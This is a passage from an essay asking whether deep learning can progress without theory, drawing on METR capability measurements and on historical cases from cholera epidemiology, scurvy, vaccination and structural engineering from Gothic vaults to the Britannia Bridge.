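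The November report also covered tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving on tasks that are hard to score, as Kinniment and colleagues found, but from a lower starting point.

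*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected horizons with data from real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap suggests that models perform far better on benchmarks than on messy work. It does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, because Naam obtained the projections by converting scores on another index of capability.

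Premise 2 therefore holds up very well for tasks with a quick and reliable score. It is probably true for other tasks too, but the pace is slower and much harder to measure. We would expect this difference from Donoho's explanation.

### Is this progress free of theory?

Critics of the argument can object that deep learning has always relied on theory. Gradient descent relies on calculus. The statistical methods that prevailed in speech recognition used hidden Markov models, which come from probability theory. The cheap computation that Sutton emphasizes depends on chips whose designers use the physics of semiconductors.

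All of this is true, but it barely weakens premises 2 and 3 if we read them carefully. An engineer can use calculus to reduce a network's error on its training data, but calculus does not explain why the result works on new data, or which of two designs will work better. On those questions, engineers have mostly relied on trials and empirical laws. "Theory-free" describes how they choose between designs, even if their tools use plenty of older theory.

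The objection matters more to anyone who thinks technology in general can do without theory. Deep learning has always been able to draw on calculus, probability and physics, so its history cannot show how a technology would fare without any causal theory.

### What a fast pace leaves open

Even very fast progress does not show what iteration has failed to find, because we cannot compare it with what would have happened if researchers had had a good theory in 2015. They might have reached today's models sooner, or with much less electricity, or they might have wasted years on elegant mathematics, as LeCun would expect.

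Reliability is a clearer case because the difficulty comes from the trials themselves. Many people would want a model to succeed 99 per cent of the time before leaving it to work alone. In its January essay, METR estimates that measuring a time horizon at that level would take about 300 very different tasks for each range of task lengths. Almost none could be faulty. If 2 per cent were broken, no model could score above 98 per cent, and every model's 99 per cent horizon would come out as zero.

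The number of trials needed to show that a model is reliable grows quickly as the standard rises. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 independent tasks in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). An engineer who sees 300 straight successes can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, the engineer would need about three million straight successes on tasks that resemble those the model will be used for. Premise 4 is weakest here, since each trial may take few resources but millions are needed.

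A defender can answer that people routinely use unreliable tools safely by checking the results. That is a good answer when checking is much easier than doing the work, as it often is with code, but it is less convincing when nobody can tell a good result from a bad one until much later.

### A weak conclusion and a strong one

People who say that deep learning does not need theory may mean that engineers can currently make networks more capable without it. The evidence for this is excellent, at least for tasks with a reliable score, but the claim is quite modest. Theory may still save engineers a lot of time and money, and a method that makes networks more capable may do nothing to make them safer.

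Others mean that engineers will never need a theory for any purpose. Neither the five premises nor measurements like METR's support this strong conclusion. Premise 5 is that a theory will be easier to develop later, which justifies postponing the search but not abandoning it. Such measurements cover only tasks that somebody has already built and scored.

The weak conclusion also doesn't settle how many people should work on theory. If nearly everyone in the field is already iterating, moving a few of them into theory takes little away from iteration. The case for moving them depends on whether they would find anything useful, which is a separate question from whether iteration is going well.

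Faster progress also makes premise 5 harder to assess. If AI systems take over much of the research, they may make a theory far easier to find. But the same acceleration alarms Mowshowitz because it leaves people less time to find out what might go wrong. So far models have been better at tasks with checkable answers than at work such as designing a useful evaluation, and choosing which theoretical ideas to pursue seems more like designing an evaluation. Networks could therefore become much more powerful before AI systems become much better at helping engineers explain them.

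## Epidemiology and the theory of contagion

The first premise of the wait-and-see argument is that technologies usually come before the theories that explain them. Epidemiology, the study of how diseases spread through populations, is a useful place to test this historical claim. In 1850s London, an accurate empirical law of cholera deaths and a rival account of their cause led to different advice.

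Cholera causes such violent diarrhoea that a patient can die of dehydration within a day. It killed about 53,000 people in England in 1849. Doctors disagreed about how it spread, and most suspected bad air.

### Farr's law of elevation

William Farr ran the statistics department of the office that registered every death in England. In the General Register Office's *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation* (1852), he grouped London's districts by their height above the Thames at high water and found that the cholera death rate fell as the ground rose. Eyler (2001), in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, gives his formula:

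C = C′ (e′ + a) / (e + a)

Here C is the number of deaths per 10,000 people at a height of e feet, C′ is the number at some other height e′, and a is a constant, which Farr put at 12.8. Districts about 90 feet up had 22 deaths per 10,000. For districts 10 feet up, the formula then gives 22 × 102.8 / 22.8, or 99, and the true figure was 102. The match was close at most heights:

| Height (feet) | 0 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 100 | 350 |
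|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated deaths per 10,000 | 174 | 99 | 53 | 34 | 27 | 22 | 20 | 6 |
| Observed deaths per 10,000 | 177 | 102 | 65 | 34 | 27 | 22 | 17 | 7 |

Farr even had a physical reason for the constant. He supposed that people spend their time about 13 feet above the ground, since they live in houses and are often upstairs. William Duncan, Liverpool's medical officer, then found that deaths there followed the same law.

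Farr thought that rotting matter near the river gave off a poison that thinned out as it rose. He estimated that about four million gallons of water evaporated from the polluted Thames into London's air on a summer day. If cholera spread this way, people could protect themselves by living higher up. Farr advised people with the means to leave infected districts for healthier ones, armies to camp on high, dry ground, and colonists to build their towns on hills. He also passed on another doctor's precautions about drinking water, which he thought nobody could prudently neglect.

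### Snow's comparison of neighbours

That doctor was John Snow, a London physician who specialised in anaesthetics. Snow had noticed that cholera begins in the gut, without the general fever that comes first in many other diseases. He inferred that patients swallow a poison that multiplies inside them and leaves in their excreta. Where sewage reached the drinking water, one patient could therefore infect thousands of people.

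The matter was hard to settle from the deaths of 1849, because London's low-lying districts also tended to have dirty water. Farr's own report gives 15 deaths per 10,000 in districts supplied from the Thames upstream, at Kew and Hammersmith, and 123 per 10,000 in districts supplied from between Battersea and Waterloo Bridge.

In 1852 the Lambeth Company moved its intake up the Thames, beyond the reach of London's sewage. Its rival, the Southwark and Vauxhall Company, kept pumping from Battersea. The two had competed for customers house by house, so their pipes ran down the same streets and next-door neighbours often drank different water. Snow's *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London* (1856) describes some 300,000 people, rich and poor, divided only by their water supply. This was very nearly an intervention in the strict sense, since the Lambeth Company had changed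 its customers' water but not their elevation, air or wealth.

When cholera returned in 1854, Snow went from door to door to find out which company supplied each house where someone had died. Tenants often had no idea, so he took samples home. The tide carried sea salt as far as Battersea that summer, and the Southwark and Vauxhall water held nearly forty grains of salt per gallon, compared with less than one in the Lambeth water. A little silver nitrate was enough to tell them apart. Snow's table for the first seven weeks of the epidemic gives these figures:

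| Source of water | Deaths per 10,000 houses | Cholera deaths | Houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambeth (upstream) | 37 | 98 | 26,107 |
| Southwark and Vauxhall (Battersea) | 315 | 1,263 | 40,046 |
| All other London houses | 59 | 1,422 | 256,423 |

Houses with Battersea water had more than eight times the death rate of houses with Lambeth water, but Farr's formula would give neighbours on the same street the same rate. The rate for the other houses should be 55 by Snow's own counts, though this doesn't affect the argument.

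Snow's evidence had a serious weakness at first. He did not know how many houses each company supplied in the shared streets, so he divided the deaths by each company's total number of customers. As Eyler recounts, the reviewer Edmund Parkes pointed out that the companies' whole territories differed in elevation, income and housing. Two years later Snow obtained better though still imperfect figures, in which the death rate was much higher among Southwark and Vauxhall customers in every shared subdistrict.

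Comparing two adjoining parishes shows the same thing more simply, because their elevations stayed the same while the water supply to most of one changed. In 1849, when both companies supplied foul water, Christchurch had a slightly higher death rate than St Saviour's. By 1853 most of Christchurch had the new Lambeth water, and 43 people in every 100,000 died there, compared with 227 in St Saviour's.

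The practical difference was large because few families in Southwark could afford to move to a hill, but they could boil their water, and a company could move its intake. Moving might also have protected them less than Farr's formula predicted. Brixton is 56 feet above the river, and the formula gives about 33 deaths per 10,000 at that height, but Brixton had 55 per 10,000 in 1849.

Even so, Snow's contemporaries had reason to doubt him. Eyler considers Snow more dogmatic than Farr, because Snow ignored awkward cases, and points out that nobody had shown how the water caused the disease. Farr could still suppose that it poisoned the air as it evaporated from cisterns. He changed his mind gradually. In 1866 cholera was concentrated in the area that the East London Company supplied, and investigators found that the company had been illegally pumping from a contaminated reservoir. Farr then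 accepted that water was the main route, although he kept a revised version of his elevation law.

### What germ theory added to a sand filter

Robert Koch, a German physician, identified the cholera bacterium in 1883 and 1884, during epidemics in Egypt and India. From then on, investigators could look for the cause of the disease in water samples.

A famous demonstration came from the cholera epidemic of 1892 in Hamburg and Altona, neighbouring cities on the Elbe. Hamburg supplied unfiltered river water. Altona drew its water downstream of both cities' sewer outlets but filtered it slowly through sand. Cholera made about 18,000 people ill in Hamburg that autumn and killed 8,200 of them. According to *History of Sanitation*, Koch said that it "went right up to the boundary of Altona and then stopped", although the boundary ran between houses and sometimes through them. *History of Sanitation*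 also describes a crowded court on the Hamburg side that got its water from an Altona main and escaped the epidemic.

Sand filters like those that protected Altona predate germ theory. Engineers had been building them since the 1820s, mainly to make water clear. The theory gave them a way to tell whether a filter was working, which they could not judge reliably from the water's clarity. The staff of Millbank Prison in London filtered Thames water through sand and charcoal until it looked clean, yet in every epidemic the prisoners suffered more from cholera than people in the streets nearby.

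Koch's *Water-Filtration and Cholera* (1894) describes a similar failure at an asylum in Nietleben, in central Germany. The asylum had outgrown its filters, and the staff kept the water flowing by scraping the sand clean every few days. The layer of mud that settles on top of the sand does most of the filtering, and the staff were removing it almost as soon as it formed. Chemists tested the water occasionally and found nothing wrong, but a bacteriologist later counted 302,400 germs per cubic centimetre in the river water and 52,410 in the filtered water. Koch thought a single count beforehand could have prevented the asylum's cholera outbreak.

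At Altona the engineers held the flow to 100 millimetres an hour and usually kept the bacterial count below 20, even though they started with some of the foulest river water in Germany. The count also helped them find faults in the filters. Typhoid, which also spreads through water, had broken out in Altona after several hard frosts. In January 1891 the count jumped to 2,615 shortly before an outbreak, which led one doctor to suspect that ice was damaging the filters. Koch wanted engineers to test each filter separately, because a weekly sample of the mixed water could miss a single faulty one.

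### Vaccines aimed at a known target

Researchers who can grow a microbe can also weaken or kill it and use it as a vaccine. Louis Pasteur did this for anthrax in animals in 1881, and Waldemar Haffkine made a cholera vaccine in 1892.

Polio shows why details of the cause matter. In 1935, two teams tested vaccines on thousands of American children, some of whom became paralysed or died. By the early 1950s, researchers had learned that there are three types of poliovirus and that immunity to one gives little protection against the others. Jonas Salk therefore included killed virus of all three types in his vaccine, introduced in 1955. Someone who tested a one-type vaccine without knowing this might have seen it work in one town and fail in the next.

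Later vaccines depended even more on knowledge of the mechanism. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed a vaccine within days. It could do so because researchers knew from studying related viruses that antibodies to one protein, the spike, would block infection. The designers knew from theory what to try, but they still needed trials, which took most of the year, to find out whether the vaccine was safe and effective.

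### How many people need to be immune

In 1927 William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published a mathematical model of epidemics based on contagion. Its simplest form divides a population into a share S who can catch the disease, a share I who are infectious, and a share R who have recovered and are immune.

Suppose that an infectious person has β contacts a day that are close enough to pass on the disease. Only a share S of those contacts are with people who can catch it, so each infectious person causes βS new infections a day, and all of them together cause βSI. Suppose also that a fraction γ of infectious people recover each day, which makes the average infection last 1/γ days. Then

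dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

We can rewrite the middle equation as dI/dt = γI(βS/γ − 1). Epidemiologists call β/γ the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. The number of infectious people therefore grows only while R0 × S is greater than 1.

If vaccination makes a share v of the population immune beforehand, S starts at 1 − v. The disease cannot take off if R0(1 − v) is at most 1, which means that v must be at least

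1 − 1/R0

With an R0 of 3, the herd immunity threshold is two thirds. If 70 per cent of people are immune, each case infects 3 × 0.3, or 0.9 others. A hundred imported cases then lead to 90 more, then 81, and the outbreak dies out after about 1,000 cases in all. If only 60 per cent are immune, each case infects 1.2 others, so a hundred cases lead to 120, then 144, and the outbreak grows. A planner who knows R0 can therefore work out, before anyone is vaccinated, that a few percentage points of coverage near the threshold can decide whether an outbreak dies out or grows.

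Kermack and McKendrick also worked out how an epidemic ends. Dividing the first equation by the third gives dS/dR = −R0 S. If almost everyone is susceptible at the start, the solution is

S = e^(−R0 R)

When the epidemic ends, nobody is infectious, so R equals 1 − S. For an R0 of 3, the final S is about 0.06, so 94 per cent of people catch the disease. This is far above the two-thirds threshold because many people are still infectious when the epidemic passes it, and they infect others. At the peak, when S is one third, about 30 per cent of the population is infectious at once. A health service could use that figure to estimate how many beds it would need.

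Case counts alone would not give any of these answers. Suppose cases of two diseases both grow at a rate of 0.2 a day, doubling every three and a half days. Early in an epidemic, the growth rate is β − γ. If people with the first disease stay infectious for five days, γ is 0.2, β is 0.4 and R0 is 2, so half the population must be immune. If people with the second stay infectious for ten days, γ is 0.1, β is 0.3 and R0 is 3, so the threshold is two thirds. The daily reports would be the same for both, and the planner would need to know how the disease spreads to see why the infectious period matters.

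Ronald Ross, who had shown that mosquitoes carry malaria, used a similar argument before the First World War. He calculated that malaria would die out once there were few enough mosquitoes per person. This made eliminating malaria look possible, despite critics who thought it pointless to attack mosquitoes because nobody could kill them all.

The model assumes that people mix evenly and that immunity lasts. Early estimates of R0 for COVID-19 were close to 3, which put the herd immunity threshold at about two thirds of the population. But immunity to infection faded and new variants spread more easily, so transmission continued even in countries where well over two thirds of people had been vaccinated or infected. A model can also fit the data well when its assumptions are wrong. Kermack and McKendrick's curve closely matched plague deaths in Bombay in 1905 and 1906, even though people there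 mostly caught plague from rats' fleas, which the equations leave out.

Field workers can also find a better strategy than one based on a calculated average. The World Health Organization's smallpox campaign at first aimed to vaccinate 80 per cent of people in each affected country. In eastern Nigeria in 1966, William Foege's team did not have enough vaccine for that, so they traced each case and vaccinated the people around it. The outbreak ended, and this became the campaign's main strategy. Although the shortage prompted the change, the team chose whom to vaccinate by working out where the disease would spread next.

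### Sewers built to stop a smell

People who favour acting without a correct theory can also find excellent examples in the history of public health, and London's sewers may be the best. According to Paneth (1998), the central idea of Victorian sanitary reform was that polluted air and water, poor sanitation and damp surroundings cause disease. Edwin Chadwick, the reformer who did most to spread this idea, believed that a strong enough smell was itself a disease.

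In the hot summer of 1858 the smell of the Thames became unbearable in Parliament, which then paid for a large network of sewers. Joseph Bazalgette designed them to carry the city's waste several miles downriver. London's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, struck mainly in the East End, where the new sewers were not yet working. The sewers were only part of the reason the epidemics ended, because an Act of 1852 had also made water companies move their intakes upriver and filter their water. But the sewers surely saved many lives, and people would have died if Parliament had waited for doctors to agree about cholera.

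The false theory that bad air caused disease worked here because the filth that smelled also carried the germs, so an engineer who removed it to get rid of the smell also removed the danger. But this worked only if the filth stayed out of drinking water. During the epidemic of 1849, officials who wanted to clear the smell from London's sewers kept flushing them into the Thames, which many people drank from. Someone who believed that only bad air caused disease had no reason to ask whether a sewer emptied upstream or downstream of a water intake.

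### Vaccination before germs

Smallpox vaccination is an even stronger case. Doctors in Asia had long protected people by giving them a mild dose of smallpox, and the practice spread through Britain after 1721. It killed about 2 per cent of patients, while smallpox caught in the ordinary way killed 20 to 30 per cent. In 1796 the English doctor Edward Jenner tried a safer method, based on country people's claim that milkmaids who had caught cowpox never got smallpox. He took matter from a milkmaid's sore, scratched it into the arm of an eight-year-old boy, and later exposed the boy to smallpox, which did not make him ill.

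Jenner knew nothing of viruses or the immune system, and vaccination preceded germ theory by about eighty years. Yet it spread across much of the world within a decade, and it remained the basis of the campaign that in 1977 ended smallpox, the only human disease ever eradicated.

Doctors ran into limits that they could not foresee. Jenner believed that vaccination protected people for life, and only new outbreaks among the vaccinated showed that the protection faded. Passing the vaccine from one person's arm to another's sometimes also passed on syphilis. Doctors corrected both faults by watching what happened, as a defender of iteration would expect.

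For nearly ninety years after Jenner's experiment, nobody produced an accepted vaccine against another human disease. Pasteur's rabies vaccine followed in 1885, and vaccines against cholera, typhoid and plague arrived within the next twelve years. Germ theory explains only part of this progress, because better microscopes and ways of growing bacteria also contributed a lot. But Jenner's success had depended on the lucky fact that cows carry a mild relative of smallpox. Most diseases have no such relative, and doctors who did not know why cowpox worked had no way to make a substitute.

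### The cure for scurvy, found and lost

Scurvy shows what can go wrong when people have a remedy but no explanation for it. On long voyages, the disease rotted sailors' gums, reopened old wounds and killed many of them. In 1747 James Lind, a surgeon on HMS *Salisbury*, divided twelve men with scurvy into pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. Five pairs were given cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water or a medicinal paste, and the sixth ate two oranges and a lemon each day. The fruit ran out after six days, but by then one of the two men eating it was fit for duty and the other was recovering well.

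Lind's trial was very good, but he did not know what to conclude from it. He believed that damp air caused scurvy by blocking perspiration, and that citrus was one remedy among several. He recommended heating the juice for hours until it became a syrup, so that ships could store it. We now know that vitamin C prevents scurvy, and that heat and storage destroy most of it.

The Royal Navy finally began issuing lemon juice generally in 1795, and scurvy fell sharply. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 men with scurvy in 1780 and two in 1806.

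In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to limes from the British West Indies. This seemed sensible, since limes were at least as acidic and many doctors thought the acid prevented scurvy. But lime juice has only about a quarter as much vitamin C as lemon juice, and the navy's way of bottling and storing it removed most of that. Hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages so much that sailors reached fresh food before they fell ill.

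Polar explorers were away for longer, and scurvy broke out on a British Arctic expedition in 1875. An inquiry blamed the sledge parties for leaving their lime juice behind, although some of the sick had been drinking it regularly on board. In the 1890s, a ship's crew in the Arctic took lime juice every day and still got scurvy, while men ashore who ate fresh bear meat stayed well without it. This was useful evidence, since fresh meat contains a little vitamin C. But some doctors concluded that scurvy was a kind of poisoning from badly preserved meat, and that citrus, which had once almost cleared a hospital of the disease, had never been important.

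In 1907 two Norwegian scientists, Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich, accidentally gave guinea pigs scurvy while studying a different disease. Guinea pigs are among the few animals that cannot make their own vitamin C, so researchers could now use them to test which foods prevent scurvy. By 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues in London had used the animals to show how weak lime juice was against scurvy. Chemists identified the vitamin in the early 1930s. After that, people could settle which fruit to carry by measuring the vitamin in each one and comparing it with the roughly 10 milligrams a day that prevent scurvy.

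The navy's rule of thumb had no stated limits, so the people who changed the fruit could not know that the rule no longer applied. They could not learn this from normal experience either, because short voyages ended before the failure showed.

### Premise 1 and the comparison with neural networks

Premise 1 is largely right that practice came before theory. People used citrus juice, vaccination, sewers and sand filters before they could explain why these worked, and refusing to use any of them without a theory would have been a terrible mistake. This supports building neural networks now, before we have a theory of them.

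This history gives much weaker support for leaving theory until later. Naval surgeons had more than a century of experience with citrus and still could not tell the navy which fruit to buy. Developing a new vaccine, or setting a target for how many people to vaccinate, required earlier work on causes. Snow began that work while most doctors thought it unnecessary, and he died before they accepted it.

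One weakness of the comparison with deep learning is that cholera and scurvy each have a single necessary cause, and removing it prevents the disease. A network's good performance probably depends on many parts that have adapted to one another, so there may be no single cause to find.

Causal knowledge may also matter less in epidemiology than this history suggests. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* (Broadbent and Grote, 2022) argues that researchers should cautiously try machine learning on public health problems without first requiring it to identify causes. It discusses a DeepMind system that predicts sudden kidney injury in hospital patients, whose designers used medical theory where it improved the predictions and did not try to discover new causes. But predicting which patients will fall ill is different from predicting what a new policy would do. Broadbent and Grote give a good reason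 to try machine learning on public health problems, but they acknowledge that they had no comparable example from a classic one, such as rising obesity, so they offer no evidence yet that it would work there.

The biggest difference is that trials are much easier to run in deep learning. Farr wrote that investigators could not settle the decisive questions about cholera by experiments that put lives at risk, and Snow had to wait for a water company to move its pipes. Hugging Face's engineers could have tested a change comparable to replacing lemons with limes within days. Epidemiology therefore probably exaggerates how much a theory would help engineers improve a network's score on a familiar task. It is a better guide to failures that do not appear under the usual test conditions, as scurvy did not appear on short steamship voyages.

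## Structural engineering and the theory of stress

The navy's remedy for scurvy failed after the fruit changed. In building, size is the condition that changes most often, because people keep wanting higher vaults and longer bridges. Nobody can test a record-breaking bridge at full size without building it, so the history of structures is useful for seeing how far a working rule can be extended and what a theory adds.

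### Building by proportion

Medieval master builders designed churches mainly by proportion. In one late Gothic manual, the width of the choir determines almost everything else. According to Huerta (2006), in *Galileo was Wrong*, the thickness of a wall should be a tenth of the choir's width, and the depth of a buttress, which props the wall from outside, should be three tenths of it. A choir 10 metres wide therefore needs walls 1 metre thick, and one 20 metres wide needs walls 2 metres thick. Jacques Heyman, in *Why ancient cathedrals stand up*, traces such rules back to a builder's manual partly preserved in the biblical book of Ezekiel, and says that builders found the right shapes by trial and error.

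The rules worked over a wide range of sizes. The dome of San Biagio in Montepulciano spans 14 metres and the dome of St Peter's in Rome spans 42, but they look much alike in a drawing without a scale.

Heyman's explanation begins with stress, which is force divided by the area that carries it. A column of medium sandstone could be 2 kilometres high before its own weight crushed the stone at the bottom, and a granite column could be 10 kilometres high. The tallest Gothic vault is 48 metres above the floor. Piers carry more than their own weight, but even those under a cathedral tower bear less than a tenth of the stress that would crush the stone, and flying buttresses bear about a hundredth.

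Masonry is much worse at resisting a pull than a push, because mortar is weak. An arch usually fails when its joints open like hinges and the stones fold up, so its stability depends on its shape. In 1675 the English scientist Robert Hooke compared an arch to a hanging chain. A chain settles into a curve in which each link only pulls on the next. The same curve turned upside down is a path along which stones can push on one another. Engineers call this path a line of thrust, and an arch can stand if one fits inside its stonework. For a semicircular arch, this requires a thickness of about one eighteenth of the span, and a typical safe arch is two or three times that thick.

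This explains why the rules scaled. If a builder doubles every dimension of an arch, each stone becomes eight times as heavy. All the forces grow by the same factor and keep their directions, so the line of thrust stays in the same place relative to the stones. The stress doubles, but it starts so low that this hardly matters. In *Block models of the masonry arch and vault*, Huerta adds that, for the same reason, builders could rely on small models to show how a full-size structure would behave, which helps to explain their progress from Roman times to the Renaissance.

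The rules had a limit, but no medieval builder reached it. Huerta calculates that strength starts to matter more than shape at a span of about 128 metres, for semicircular arches of ordinary sandstone with a generous safety allowance. The largest medieval arch, at Trezzo in Italy, spanned 72 metres.

Heyman's analysis assumes that stones never crush or slide, and Bagi has found simple arrangements of blocks that collapse even though a balanced set of forces exists within them. But the analysis fits the historical record well for ordinary arches and vaults.

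### The collapse at Beauvais

The best-known failure of Gothic building is the cathedral at Beauvais, in northern France. Its builders began in 1225 and raised the choir vault to 48 metres, compared with 42 at nearby Amiens. The vault stood for about twelve years and fell in November 1284.

Crushed stone is an unlikely cause of the 1284 collapse at Beauvais, because the average stress in the main piers is only 1.3 newtons per square millimetre. Several large churches that are still standing have higher stresses, according to Huerta's figures. Poor foundations are also unlikely to have caused the collapse, since a recent geotechnical study, *Cathédrale de Beauvais*, found nothing to support that explanation.

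According to Beauvais Cathedral's own history, the collapse happened when the flying buttresses twisted and broke, probably in a storm. *Beauvais Cathedral* (Rodríguez Elizalde, 2025) reviews the other theories. In 1854 the architect Eugène Viollet-le-Duc blamed the collapse on the failure of some slender stone shafts between the flying buttresses. Heyman argued that the structure as a whole was stable, since it had stood for twelve years, and that something small and local must have set off the collapse. Maury Wolfe and Robert Mark tested a plastic model in the 1970s and concluded that changing winds had cracked a pier.

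*The Collapse of the Beauvais Cathedral in 1284* (Como, 2009) gives the explanation that would matter most for the rules of proportion. Mortar creeps, or slowly deforms under a steady load. Como suggests that this made the tall, thin piers gradually bow, which moved the weight off centre and made them bow further until they buckled. This would account for the twelve-year delay, but so would a rare storm, and the evidence is not enough to decide between them.

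The builders repaired the choir without knowing why it had fallen. They doubled the number of piers, which was a sensible precaution against several of the possible causes, and the choir is still standing. But no later Gothic builder raised a higher vault. People who do not know why a structure fell can strengthen it or build something smaller, but they have trouble telling which part of the design they could safely push further.

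### Galileo's argument about size

Galileo Galilei attacked design by proportion in *Two New Sciences* (1638), a conversation among three characters. Fowler's *Galileo on Scaling* reproduces the opening scene. An old workman at the Venice shipyard has told the speakers that a big ship needs proportionally heavier supports at launch than a small one, or it might break under its own weight. One speaker finds this absurd, since a large triangle has the same properties as a small one. Galileo's spokesman replies that the workman is right and that "the larger the machine, the greater its weakness".

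If a beam sticks out from a wall and carries only its own weight, doubling its length, width and depth gives it eight times the volume and so eight times the weight. The weight also acts twice as far from the wall, so its turning effect there is sixteen times as great. The beam's resistance to bending depends on its cross-sectional area, which is four times as large, multiplied by its depth, which is twice as large. The resistance is therefore only eight times as great, so the stress doubles.

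Galileo concluded that among beams of the same material and proportions, exactly one size can just support its own weight, and every larger one breaks. He drew an animal's bone at three times its natural length, thickened enough to do the same job in a larger animal, and the drawn bone looks disproportionately fat. He also noticed that whales can exceed this limit because water supports them.

Galileo then took the argument too far, writing that nobody could build "ships, palaces, or temples of enormous size", although builders in Italy had already scaled up palaces and temples successfully. Huerta points out that the argument is correct for any structure where strength is the limit, but stone buildings have so much strength to spare that shape is the limit instead. Historians of engineering repeated Galileo's mistake of applying the argument to stone buildings for three centuries, and some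 of them wondered how medieval builders had managed so well with methods the historians considered ignorant.

### Bending and buckling

Galileo also made a mistake in calculating how much a beam can bear. He supposed that a breaking beam pivots about its bottom edge while every fibre in the cross-section pulls with its full strength. For a beam of width b and depth h, made of a material that breaks at stress σ, that gives a bending strength of

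σbh² / 2

In fact only half the cross-section pulls. The other half pushes, and a layer in the middle does neither. The stress grows steadily from zero at that layer to σ at the outer edge, so the average over the stretched half is σ/2, and the total pull is σ/2 × bh/2, or σbh/4. An equal push acts on the other side, two thirds of the depth away. Multiplying the force by that distance gives

σbh² / 6

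Galileo's answer was therefore three times too large. His argument about size survives because the mistake affects large and small beams equally.

Antoine Parent published the correct analysis in 1713, but engineers were slow to adopt it. According to Newton Excel Bach's *The history of the theory of beam bending* (2008), early tests did not agree with it, and around 1800 a leading French engineering school still taught Galileo's coefficient of 1/2 for stone and a coefficient of 1/3 for wood. The tests may have been wrong, perhaps because engineers had measured the strength of stone badly. Either way, a fitted coefficient can work well for rectangular beams like those tested, but it gives no guidance for beams of other shapes.

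The general relation, which the French engineer Claude-Louis Navier taught in the 1820s, covers other shapes too:

stress = My / I

M is the bending moment, or turning effect, at a point along the beam. y is the distance from the unstressed middle layer. I is the second moment of area, which is larger when more of the material lies far from that layer. For a rectangle, I is bh³/12.

Suppose a wooden beam 4 metres long, 100 millimetres wide and 200 deep rests on supports at its ends. A load of 10,000 newtons, about the weight of a tonne, hangs from the middle. The bending moment there is a quarter of the load times the length, or 10,000 newton-metres, and the formula gives a stress of 15 newtons per square millimetre at the top and bottom edges. If a carpenter lays the same beam flat, the stress doubles to 30.

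We can also check Galileo's argument. If the wood weighs 5,000 newtons per cubic metre, the beam's own weight causes a stress of 0.3 newtons per square millimetre. Doubling every dimension raises this to 0.6. Multiplying every dimension by a hundred would raise it to 30, enough to break many kinds of timber with no added load.

Long, thin columns fail differently. Press down on an upright plastic ruler and it bows sideways long before the plastic crushes. In the eighteenth century the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler worked out the load at which this happens. For a column of length L whose ends are free to pivot, it is

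P = π²EI / L²

Here E is the stiffness of the material. The formula does not include the material's strength, so a slender column made from stronger steel of the same stiffness buckles at the same load. A solid steel bar 2 metres long and 20 millimetres square buckles at about 6,600 newtons, but crushing a short block of ordinary steel of that thickness takes about 100,000. An engineer who tested only short blocks would overestimate the load the bar can carry by a factor of about fifteen.

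### What engineers could do with the theory

With these formulas, engineers could look for better shapes before making anything. A hollow square tube 52 millimetres across, with walls 2 millimetres thick, uses the same amount of steel as the solid bar. Its second moment of area is 12.5 times that of the bar, and Euler's formula gives a buckling load of about 82,000 newtons. Engineers used the same reasoning for the I-shaped steel beam, which has most of its metal at the top and bottom, where the stress is greatest. The Gothic rules gave no guidance on iron or steel, since they had only been successful in stone.

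Engineers could also check a design that nobody had built. Around 1500 Leonardo da Vinci drew a bridge with a single arch of 240 metres across the Golden Horn in Istanbul, more than three times the span at Trezzo. Huerta reports that an engineer analysed the drawing in 1953, found a maximum stress of 10 newtons per square millimetre, and concluded that the bridge would have been feasible.

A third benefit was that engineers could state a safety factor, the load or stress that would cause failure divided by the expected one. If the wooden beam breaks at 45 newtons per square millimetre and will carry 15, its safety factor is three. Medieval builders also left margins, but could not say how large those margins were or what they protected against.

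A safety factor covers only the kind of failure that the engineer calculated. Huerta gives the example of a stone arch with a span of 18 metres, which needs to be about 1 metre thick to stand at all. Adding another 8 centimetres brings the stress down to a fifth of the stone's crushing strength, which is a safety factor of 5 against crushing, but the arch would still be on the verge of folding up.

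Restorers can make a similar mistake. At the cathedral of Palma de Mallorca, very slender columns resist a sideways push from the vaults of the aisles. The builders piled pyramids of stone on the arches above, so that their weight would press straight down and keep the combined force inside the columns. An engineer who thinks only about stress might remove the pyramids to lighten the load, and the building could collapse.

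### The Britannia Bridge

In 1845 the railway engineer Robert Stephenson had to carry trains across the Menai Strait in Wales. He proposed running them through wrought-iron tubes with main spans of about 460 feet. The longest existing wrought-iron spans were only about 30 feet, so no rule of thumb applied to spans anywhere near that long.

William Fairbairn, who knew how iron ships behaved, tested model tubes for Stephenson. Load Paths (2021) explains that Fairbairn realised the results would not scale simply to full size, and recommended bringing in the mathematician Eaton Hodgkinson to find relationships that would. They needed him because, by Galileo's argument, enlarging a model sixfold multiplies its strength by 36 but its weight by 216.

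Stephenson had wanted an elliptical tube, but Fairbairn found that a rectangular one was more efficient. The tests also showed that the thin plates along the top kept crumpling, which the simple formulas don't account for. The Happy Pontist's *Welsh Bridges 18 Britannia Bridge* (2020) describes this buckling as the key issue in the design.

If we make the hollow steel column 102 millimetres across with walls 1 millimetre thick, it contains almost the same amount of steel as before. Euler's formula gives it a buckling load of about 339,000 newtons, but the thin walls would start to ripple at less than a tenth of that. The formula describes a column that bends as a whole and keeps the shape of its cross-section, so it is badly wrong when the walls give way first.

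Fairbairn solved this by building the top of the tube as a row of cells, like smaller tubes side by side. He then tested a model with a span of 75 feet, about a sixth of full size, and strengthened whichever part failed. In one trial the bottom tore apart, and Fairbairn concluded that the top was now stronger than it needed to be. A quarter of a ton of extra iron had raised the breaking load from about 35 tons to 56.

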